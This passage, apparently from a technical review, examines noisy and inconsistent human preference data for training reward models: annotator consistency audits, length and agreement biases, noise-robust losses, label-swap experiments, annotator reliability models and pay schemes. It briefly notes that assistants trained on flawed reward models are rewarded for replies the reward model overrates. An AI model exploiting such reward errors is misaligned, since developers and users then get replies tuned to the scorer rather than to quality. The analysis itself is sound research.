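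The measure also favours people who score near the top of the scale. Suppose one annotator rates the harm of five prompts about weapons as 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Another sees the same differences but judges every prompt 50 points more harmful. The scale stops at 100, so she gives 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The variance of her scores is 16 instead of 200, although she is no better at repeating her judgments. Dividing by her overall variance doesn't fully correct this if she uses more of the scale for other themes. The link between consistency and severity may therefore come partly from the scale's upper limit.

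The figure of 18.6% is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half reversed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 reversals would be 11.3%. The two counts together make 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

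### Noise or missing preferences

Critics of the audit could object that a better noise model could handle inconsistent annotators, for example by estimating each person's noise scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different causes of inconsistency need different remedies. In their view, developers should discard answers from people with no preference, reword misleading questions and keep sincere disagreements. They also argue that ordinary noise models can't explain why inconsistent annotators are more lenient, but the bounded rating scale may produce that pattern.

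Their argument about remedies is more convincing. A model can include a group of people who answer at random, as Converse's model of voters did, but one answer per question isn't enough to identify them.

Another objection is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear questions consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This makes it unlikely that a few careless people caused all of them. But a person can pass an attention check and then drag a slider carelessly when scoring a greeting, so inattention could still explain many of the 44 cases.

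They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 budget and gives 100 repeats per person. If an annotator repeats her own rating 70% of the time, 100 repeats estimate that rate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. With their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats, the standard error would be over 10 points. That is precise enough to catch some random responders but not to rank annotators by reliability.

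### Consistent annotators who mean different things

Asking annotators the same question again can't show whether they understand it differently from one another. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently even though their ratings measure different things. Psychologists call a measure invariant if it works the same way in different groups of people.

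Differential item functioning analysis tests this by comparing people from different groups who respond similarly to other items. In a school test, for example, a question functions differently if boys and girls with the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. For AI replies, a researcher could match annotators by how often they call other replies helpful, then compare their judgments of the letter that quotes housing regulations:

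| Annotators matched by their other answers | Group 1 calls the letter helpful | Group 2 calls the letter helpful | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 27% | 4 |
| Lenient | 86% | 60% | 4 |

At both levels of strictness, the odds that an annotator calls the letter helpful are four times as high in group 1 as in group 2. The researcher has matched annotators on general leniency, so it can't explain the difference. If group 2 is more likely to call the apologetic letter helpful, the groups may be using different meanings of "helpful".

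The groups may also share a definition of "helpful" but value information and sympathy differently. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask annotators what they meant, or replace "helpful" with narrower questions. Improving the question would help only if the groups understand the word differently.

The method requires annotator identities, group information, and enough shared items that both groups interpret the same way. If the groups interpret "helpful" differently for almost every reply, matching them on their other answers won't work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this analysis, but they test consistency instead in their own audit.

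### Stated priorities and rewarded features

Before talking to any models, PRISM participants said how important various qualities were to them, such as factual accuracy and creativity. Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 replies. They compared replies to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how the score changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation:

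| Feature of the reply | Change in score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Words expressing caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals or disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length was the strongest predictor, although the survey hadn't asked about it. People also perceived longer replies as more factual, and it is unclear from the data whether they rewarded length itself or the information that came with it. When participants chose between two replies from the same model, length had a smaller effect, 1.84 points. The median reply was 57 words, so the result may not apply to the much longer replies of newer models.

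Chen and colleagues tested whether people rewarded the qualities they said they wanted, and the result depended on how those qualities were measured. The first measures were simple features of the text, such as varied vocabulary for creativity. People who gave a quality higher priority didn't clearly reward the matching feature more (the average effect was 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25). The second measure was other participants' opinions of each model, and with it the average effect across all the qualities was 0.93 points. For example, people who prioritised creativity tended to give higher scores to models that others found creative.

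A gap between what people say and what they reward may therefore reflect a poor measure rather than poor self-knowledge. But opinions of a whole model are also a crude measure. Across the 21 models, ratings of different qualities had an average correlation of 0.92, so a model rated as creative was usually rated as helpful too.

Specific requests were more informative about the weight participants gave to length. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight when scoring replies. The effect held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so participants hadn't simply written the requests to justify their scores. The software that identified these requests found only about a fifth of them.

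People also differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23, in units of each person's usual spread of scores, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies when other features are equal. But the median participant had six conversations, too few to identify these people reliably. Personal information improved predictions of which reply a participant would score higher by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared preferences improved them by 1.11 points.

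### Length, flattery and the state of the rater

Asking annotators for their reasons may miss a bias towards length or flattery, just as asking the stocking shoppers missed their bias towards position. Someone who thinks a longer letter is more informative will say that she chose it for the information. When an AI model classified the written justifications collected for HelpSteer2-Preference, only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to flattery. Wang and colleagues, who collected them, took this as evidence that their instructions had focused annotators on substance. But in PRISM, people's reasons for choosing a reply closely matched the qualities they perceived in it and were only weakly related to measured features such as length.

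Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views, according to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). Chen and colleagues cite another study in which people overestimated how factual assertive replies were.

Whether a preference for replies that agree with the user is a bias depends on what the annotator is asked. If she is asked to pick the more accurate reply, favouring one because it agrees with the user is an error. If she is asked which reply she would rather receive, she may want agreement, and her answer correctly records a preference that the developer might not want to satisfy.

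Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters' emotional state may also bias preference data. Stressful work may change which replies annotators reward, for example by making comforting ones more appealing. Suppose rested annotators split evenly between a comforting reply and a plain one, while strained annotators pick the comforting one 70% of the time. If half the answers come from strained annotators, the comforting reply wins 60% of comparisons, and collecting more answers from the same mix of annotators does not remove the bias.

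This hypothesis is untested, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a plan for studying it but no results. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, not people who compare ordinary replies. Outside researchers usually can't check whether annotators experience similar strain, because the available datasets don't record their workload, breaks or what they had read earlier.

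## Experiments that train reward models on noisy answers

Audits can show that preference data contain unreliable answers, but not how much those answers harm an AI system. To measure the harm, researchers train reward models or assistants on data with known errors, or compare the results of training on real answers before and after dealing with the doubtful ones.

### The arithmetic of reversed answers

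Suppose a researcher reverses a random share ε of the answers in a dataset. If people choose reply A over reply B with probability *p*, A's share of the recorded answers becomes

(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2ε)*p* + ε.

With ε = 0.1, a share of 90% falls to 82%, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts A 1.52 above B instead of 2.20. Larger differences shrink more:

| True share choosing A | Recorded share | True difference in utility | Fitted difference | Portion that remains |
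|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |

Random reversals mainly distort cardinal utilities, because the better reply still wins most of its recorded comparisons when ε is below one half. In the table, the largest difference falls from 11 times the smallest to less than seven times the smallest.

Reversals also distort the test. If 25% of the held-out answers are reversed, a model that judges 90% of pairs correctly matches only 70% of the recorded answers, and one that judges 80% correctly matches 65%. The measured difference between the models is 5 percentage points, half the true difference.

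### Losses that allow for errors

The ordinary reward-model loss treats every recorded answer as a real choice. Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of these answers are right by luck, so the error rate ε is 0.05, and the predicted probability of a choice is 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability plus 0.05. If ε is 0.1, the same method converts a recorded share of 82% to a true share of 90% and recovers the full difference of 2.20.

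This assumption also limits the influence of surprising answers. If a model gives the chosen reply only a 1% chance of being preferred, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.99. With ε = 0.1, the magnitude is only 0.07, because a slip explains the answer better than a wrong score does.

Label smoothing hedges each answer by giving the rejected reply a little of the credit:

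loss = −(1 − ε) log P(chosen) − ε log P(rejected).

If A's recorded share is *q*, this loss is lowest when the model predicts (1 − 2ε)*q* + ε, which applies the formula for reversing answers a second time. A recorded share of 82% becomes a prediction of 76%, and the score difference shrinks from 1.52 to 1.13. Smoothing therefore doesn't undo errors, but it does stop a large network from pushing scores ever further apart on pairs with only one answer.

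Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant directly on comparisons. They looked for a loss that, averaged over random reversals, equals the ordinary loss on error-free answers. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss when the record says that A won, and L(B) the loss when it says that B won. The corrected loss M has to satisfy

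(1 − ε)M(A) + εM(B) = L(A), and

(1 − ε)M(B) + εM(A) = L(B).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

M(A) = [(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε).

For ε = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.125 L(A) − 0.125 L(B). L(B) grows without limit as the model's score for A rises, so a network that memorises a pair with one answer can push the corrected loss towards minus infinity.

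| Method, with ε = 0.1 | Prediction when A's recorded share is 82% | Best score difference for a pair with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 82% | Unlimited |
| Fixed error rate | 90% | Unlimited |
| Label smoothing | 76% | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 90% | Unlimited, with the loss falling to minus infinity |

The developer also has to know ε. If she sets it to 0.1 but the data contain no errors, the fixed error rate and robust DPO both turn a true share of 90% into 100%.

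### Errors that depend on the pair

None of these methods works if people make more errors on some pairs than on others. Suppose people truly choose A over B 60% of the time and answer that question without errors. They truly choose C over D 90% of the time, but the replies are long and technical, and 37.5% of the answers are reversed. The recorded data then show A and C each chosen 60% of the time. A developer who corrects both figures for the average error rate of 18.75% gets 66%, which is too high for A and much too low for C.

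If most annotators overlook a confident false claim, more than half of the answers on that pair are wrong, and a correction that uses a single ε below one half keeps the wrong order. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in real preference data are typically uneven in this way, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. According to the paper, the reward model memorises the wrong patterns, and training the assistant then amplifies them, because the assistant is rewarded for finding replies that the reward model overrates.

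### Artificial errors

A high share of "wrong" labels can be harmless. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated annotators who chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels differed from what error-free annotators would have chosen. The relationship predicted by the paper's theory still held, with a slightly looser fit. This noise is concentrated on close pairs and exactly matches the noise model behind the ordinary loss, so the loss needed no correction.

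In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, regardless of how close the pairs were. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the data. Swapping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected replies halved at 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one.

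Random swaps should shrink score differences before they change the order, so this contrast is to be expected, though Wu treats it as a warning that accuracy hides corruption. By the formula above, a difference halves at a swap rate of 19% if people choose one reply 90% of the time, and at about 25% if they are nearly indifferent. Wu's results are close to this. But accuracy does not show that the smaller model relied increasingly on length as Wu swapped more labels, with the correlation between score and length rising from 0.16 to 0.39.

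Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, targeting either the closest or the clearest pairs. The models learned almost nothing when he swapped the closest pairs, but their learning was largely intact when he swapped the clearest ones. This is surprising, since a single wrong label on an easy pair moves scores more. Wu's explanation is that close pairs provide a disproportionate share of the learning signal. However, the test exaggerates human error, because Wu reversed every label in the group, while an annotator who can't tell two replies apart is wrong about half the time.

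To test whether bad labels lead to bad replies, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. He judged the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were swapped and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores when it chose from more replies, but this isn't evidence of quality, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The model used as the judge is also imperfect, because the human labels it was trained on contain errors.

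### Human errors

Wu connects his swaps to an experiment on 50 people. Each person chose between pairs of AI replies and then explained each choice, but in four trials the screen showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. People failed to notice in 91% of these 200 trials. This casts doubt on using written justifications to check sincerity. It doesn't show what share of labels are wrong, because the deception came after the choice.

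Researchers can measure human errors directly only when they know the right answers. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's choices with the task's programmed reward in two datasets where a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. People contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper calls these labels exceptionally noisy and compares them with simulations in which performance fell as the share of reversed labels approached 50%.

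Random error can't explain a 60% error rate, because guessing would be wrong only half the time. Unless someone swapped the labels, people were probably judging something other than the programmed reward, such as whether the hand's movement looked controlled. A loss that corrects for random errors would be the wrong remedy.

### Margins

A margin makes use of how strongly an annotator preferred the winning reply. The developer subtracts a number *m* from the score difference before calculating the loss:

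loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(chosen score − rejected score − *m*)))].

Meta used this loss for its Llama 2 models in 2023, with larger margins for stronger preferences, and found that it improved accuracy mainly on pairs of clearly different replies. If the chosen reply already scores 1 point higher, the gradient pushing the scores apart is 0.27 without a margin and 0.50 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training widen the gap faster.

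The scores then no longer correspond to choice probabilities. With a margin of 1, two replies with equal scores each get a 27% "probability" of being preferred, so the two add up to 54% instead of 100%. The developer also chooses the margins by hand, so a "much better" that counts three times as much as a "slightly better" reflects her assumption rather than the annotator's utilities. A margin also makes training push the two scores apart more strongly, so a mistaken "much better" does more harm.

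*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how errors in graded answers affect a reward model built for such answers. With the original labels, the model's accuracy was 84.3% on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which the better reply is known. When the researchers shifted grades along the scale, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. Replacing half of the labels with random ones reduced it to 75.7%, and replacing all of them reduced it to 53.2%. Random labels favor the right reply about half the time, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about a quarter of them. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat questions, where the paper suggests that careful annotation may matter most.

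### Filtering and relabelling

Instead of correcting for errors in the loss, a developer can remove or relabel doubtful pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model on 30% of a set of human-labelled pairs and had it relabel the other 70%. They then trained a larger model on the new labels, weighting each pair by the small model's confidence:

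weight = 2 × (probability of the preferred reply) − 1.

A pair where the small model's confidence was 95% counted nine times as much as one where it was 55%. For comparison, the same larger model was trained on the human labels for the same 70% of pairs.

Their measure of success is how often a separate, existing reward model scores the trained model's reply above that of the model before preference training. The table shows averages over three datasets:

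| Larger model and method | Human labels | Small model's labels | Small model's labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, ordinary DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT-13B, robust DPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, robust DPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO on human labels, as one would expect if human errors aren't random reversals. Without weighting, the small model's labels worked about as well as people's. The improvement came from the weights, and Afzali and colleagues didn't report weighting the human labels the same way. So their experiment doesn't show whether the small model gave better labels or only identified the more useful pairs.

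In another comparison, the model trained on human labels could use all the pairs, including those that had trained the small model. On HH-RLHF, it scored higher with one pair of models (71.9% to 69.9%) and lower with another (72.7% to 75.2%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

There are also three reasons not to treat the score as a measure of the assistant's quality. First, a reward model compared the replies, not people. If the judge and the small model are both biased toward long replies, training on confident labels will raise the score whether or not people like the results. Second, the score compares each trained model with its own starting point, and the starting points differ. Before preference training, Afzali and colleagues trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, which the small model picked in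 one case and people picked in the other. A model that starts out worse can improve more often and still end up worse than the other. Third, the score measures how often replies improved, but not by how much.

The small model matched human labels on about 64% of HH-RLHF pairs, roughly as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers. So its disagreements with the labels aren't evidence that it judges worse than another person would. To find out which labels produce the better assistant, people would have to compare the two finished assistants without knowing which was which.

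### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If the data record who gave each answer, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979. It gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often she reports each answer when a given answer is correct. An algorithm alternates between estimating the correct answers, with more weight on reliable annotators, and updating each annotator's table by comparing her answers with those estimates.

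Suppose three people compare replies A and B. One is right 90% of the time and picks A, and the other two are each right 60% of the time and pick B. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. A is therefore better with a probability of 80%, although the majority chose B.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* uses this approach to train language models, with ties as a third answer. It averages the correct-answer rates in each annotator's table into a reliability score, and discards pairs whose estimated answer is a tie. The paper's claim that the method doesn't unfairly penalise people who happen to get ambiguous pairs is true of ties, but an annotator who gets many hard pairs with a definite winner will still look less reliable than one who gets easy pairs.

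Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same pair, which few preference datasets provide. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, avoids this by combining annotator reliability with Bradley–Terry utilities. If annotator *k* reports her answer correctly with probability *q*ₖ, then

P(*k* picks A over B) = *q*ₖ / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)) + (1 − *q*ₖ) / (1 + exp(*a* − *b*)).

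This is the formula for random reversals with a separate error rate, 1 − *q*ₖ, for each person. An annotator with *q*ₖ = ½ tells the developer nothing, and one with *q*ₖ = 0 always reverses the answer. Two people don't have to judge the same pair, because one person's answers about A and B also affect the model's predictions of how others compare A with C.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use a single trust value αₖ that multiplies the utility difference:

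P(*k* picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(*a* − *b*))).

The model counts an annotator's answers in favor of the replies she picks if her trust value is positive, gives them almost no weight if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. A low trust value means something different from a low *q*ₖ. Suppose two annotators, one described by Crowd-BT with *q*ₖ = 0.8 and the other by a low trust value, each pick the better reply 64% of the time when it is ahead by 1. When it is ahead by 5, the first picks it 80% of the time and the second 95%. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who click carelessly, while trust values suit people who find close calls difficult.

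Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, also estimate utilities together with each worker's competence. They report that their method withstands both spammers and workers who deliberately give wrong answers.

Reversing the sign of every trust value and every utility leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so one can't tell from the data whether most annotators are honest or most are giving opposite answers. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal utilities and equal trust, so that the majority sets the direction. In simulations with four annotators, this method found the right direction in all 200 runs when three were reliable and one reversed its answers, but was wrong every time when only one was reliable and the other three reversed theirs.

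They then trained simulated robots on answers from four programmed annotators, each of whom judged different pairs. One gave reversed answers. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. A method that treated all annotators as equally reliable almost never succeeded.

An annotator who consistently reverses her answers is more useful than one who answers at random, because the model can learn to reverse them back. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable and three random annotators produced a score of 263. Replacing one of the random annotators with one who reversed her answers raised the score to 533. But all the annotators in these experiments followed the formula that the method fits, and none had sincerely different preferences.

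### Mistaking a minority's taste for error

Suppose three of four annotators prefer the blunt letter by 2 units and the fourth prefers the apologetic one by 2. Pooling their answers gives the blunt letter 69% of the choices and a lead of 0.80, so the fourth annotator's answers narrow the gap. A model with trust values instead gives her a trust of −1 and counts her sincere votes for the apologetic letter as votes for the blunt one, so it fits a lead of 2.

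Asking her the same questions again would not reveal the mistake, because she would give the same answers. The developer could instead ask about something everyone should agree on, such as whether a letter with fewer spelling mistakes is better. An annotator who reverses her answers out of malice or confusion would get this wrong, while one who merely likes apologies would get it right. But if half of her questions concern spelling and half concern apologies, her agreements and disagreements with the other annotators cancel out, so the model assigns her a trust near zero and gives her answers almost no weight, although she is as careful as anyone else.

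The same problem affects methods that use people's ordinary conversations with an assistant. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose showing users one reply from a strong model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the strong model's reply more often, while a user who clicks at random will choose each about half the time. If attentive users choose the strong model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability ½ + η(μ − ½).

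Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each judged 50 pairs, then dropped the least attentive fifth before training an assistant with DPO. Dropping these users raised the assistant's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points across four tests. When both replies came from the same model, μ was ½, so attentive users looked just like random ones and filtering had no benefit. The attentive users were all copies of one reward model, so they had the same taste. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would receive an attentiveness score near zero, and the filter would remove her answers first.

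### Reward models for individuals and groups

A developer can allow for differences in taste by giving people different utilities instead of different levels of reliability. Training a separate reward model for each person would take far too many answers. Low-rank reward models reduce the number by assuming that everyone's utilities are combinations of a few shared scores. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, writes person *n*'s utility for a reply as

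*w*ₙ₁ × (score 1) + *w*ₙ₂ × (score 2) + …

and fits the shared scores and each person's weights at the same time, with the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

For the four annotators, two scores would be enough:

| | Weight on correct spelling | Weight on apology |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 1 | −1 |
| Fourth annotator | 1 | 1 |

The model now predicts that all four prefer the letter with fewer mistakes and that only the fourth prefers the letter with more apologies. In practice, the algorithm finds the scores itself, and they may not correspond to qualities that anyone can name.

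Once the shared scores have been learned, only a few weights are needed to model a new person. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them. But if the new person cares about something on which the original annotators agreed or had no opinion, the shared scores may not include it, and in that case no weights will capture her preference. Weights near zero are also ambiguous, because they fit both a person who answers at random and one who doesn't care.

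A developer with a utility function for each person still has to decide which reply the assistant gives. Training one reward model on pooled answers makes that decision implicitly, by ranking replies according to their Borda count. Freedman makes it explicitly, using each person's model to rank the candidate replies and then applying instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first places. She chose this rule because adding a near-copy of a reply doesn't change the result, which matters when an AI model writes many similar candidates. Her demonstration used simulated people from different centuries, so it doesn't test the procedure on real disagreement.

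Group-specific models estimate utilities for each group of answers instead of for each person. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group answers by the reasons annotators gave, by a published list of human values or by annotators' backgrounds. Each group has its own utilities and its own noise scale. However, comparisons alone can't show whether annotators in a noisier group were careless or had weaker preferences.

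Parappan and Henao report better predictions and better calibration within groups than existing methods. However, when they group answers by reasons, the model uses the annotator's written explanation to choose her group, even during testing. That explanation often reveals the answer the model has to predict. Someone who writes that she values a sincere apology has probably picked the apologetic letter. A developer predicting a new user's choice won't have the user's explanation in advance.

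### Checking and paying annotators

Developers can also try to prevent careless answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to estimate η, the share of questions an annotator answers carefully, assuming that she answers the rest at random. A company can have an expert judge some of the same pairs, or show the annotator some pairs twice and check whether she gives the same answer.

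Expert checks work poorly when careful people disagree. If 70% of people and 70% of experts prefer the same reply, a fully careful annotator agrees with an expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of questions agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, would take about 10,000 checks. Even an ideal test that used the true choice probabilities would need 100 to 500 answers on three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that many checks could pay them to label the data instead.

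With repeated questions, an annotator's agreement with herself is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful person changes her answer. If careful people repeat 95% of their answers, the annotator who is careful on 80% of questions repeats 86%, and about 110 repeats can distinguish them. But δ may not be so small. In the repeat study of AI replies, people gave the same answer only 68% of the time. If that is typical of careful people, the same comparison takes about 1,900 repeats.

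Liu and colleagues then ask how a company should pay annotators based on such checks. It could pay a fixed bonus to everyone whose agreement passes a threshold, or increase pay steadily with agreement. Either way, the company does worse than if it could observe effort directly, because the checks are noisy. In their model, increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 reduces this loss to about a quarter with steadily increasing pay, and to about 44% with a threshold bonus. No other contract makes the loss shrink at a faster rate than steadily increasing pay does as checks are added. Their result assumes that annotators can adjust their effort by any amount. In an earlier model with only a few levels of effort, threshold bonuses worked better.

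Paying for consistency also changes annotators' incentives. Someone who knows that some comparisons are repeated can earn the full bonus by always picking the longer reply, whereas Liu and colleagues assume that careless people answer at random.
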